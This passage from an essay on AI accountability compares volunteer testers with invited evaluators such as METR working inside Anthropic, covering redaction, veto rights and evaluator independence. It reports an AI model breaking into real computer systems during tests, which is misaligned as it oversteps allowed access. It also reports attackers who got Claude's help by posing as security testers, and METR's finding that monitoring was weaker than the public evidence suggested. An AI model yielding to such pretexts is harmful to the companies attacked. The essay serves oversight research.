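Misuse is the hardest objection to answer, because a safe harbour for anyone who says they are testing in good faith would also protect some attackers. A tester who asks for help with a weapon sends the same words as someone who wants to build one. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had persuaded Claude to help them attack companies, partly by claiming to be security testers.

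Companies also want to keep commercial secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. But a company could use the same reasons to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted page whether it has done so. Anthropic's answer is to show the evidence to evaluators it has invited and let them publish their conclusions.

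### What invited evaluators see, and what they owe

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on more limited terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the August 2026 report. METR tentatively agreed that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the internal version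 that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a volunteer with only the public version would have overestimated it.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is reassuring about one review, but readers can't see reviews that a company has blocked, so published reviews alone can't show how often a veto matters. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the company can't veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement, which is an improvement.

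A developer that grants access can still redact evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that it says often had several plausible interpretations.

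METR has used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Outside evaluators can also prompt a company to check its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. In August, while gathering material for the evaluator METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth case, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Volunteers could not have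 found the fourth case by using Claude, because it happened during a private test.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and entirely dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. The reviews METR published that autumn, after Gyges wrote this, weaken the suspicion that it would simply approve whatever it saw, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

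The 2005 Declaration would also forbid part of this arrangement if it applied to AI, because METR's team uses the company's offices and computers. Confidential records are safer on the company's own machines. But the rule also has a good reason, because an evaluator who needs the host's equipment will find it harder to withdraw.

| | Invited evaluators | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | Internal reports, transcripts and tools | Their own conversations and the results of their tests |
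| What the company can keep out of their reports | Confidential evidence | Nothing, unless they have signed an agreement |
| How the company can stop them | End the arrangement | Close their accounts, although they keep the records they have saved |
| Main threat to independence | Personal ties, and the need to keep their access | Funders, or volunteers with a hidden interest |

Volunteers and invited evaluators would make up for some of these weaknesses by cooperating. If volunteers collected 40 transcripts of dangerous medication advice, an invited evaluator could search the company's logs for those conversations and check whether the company already knew about the problem. The volunteers should publish their own findings whether or not the company lets the evaluator respond.
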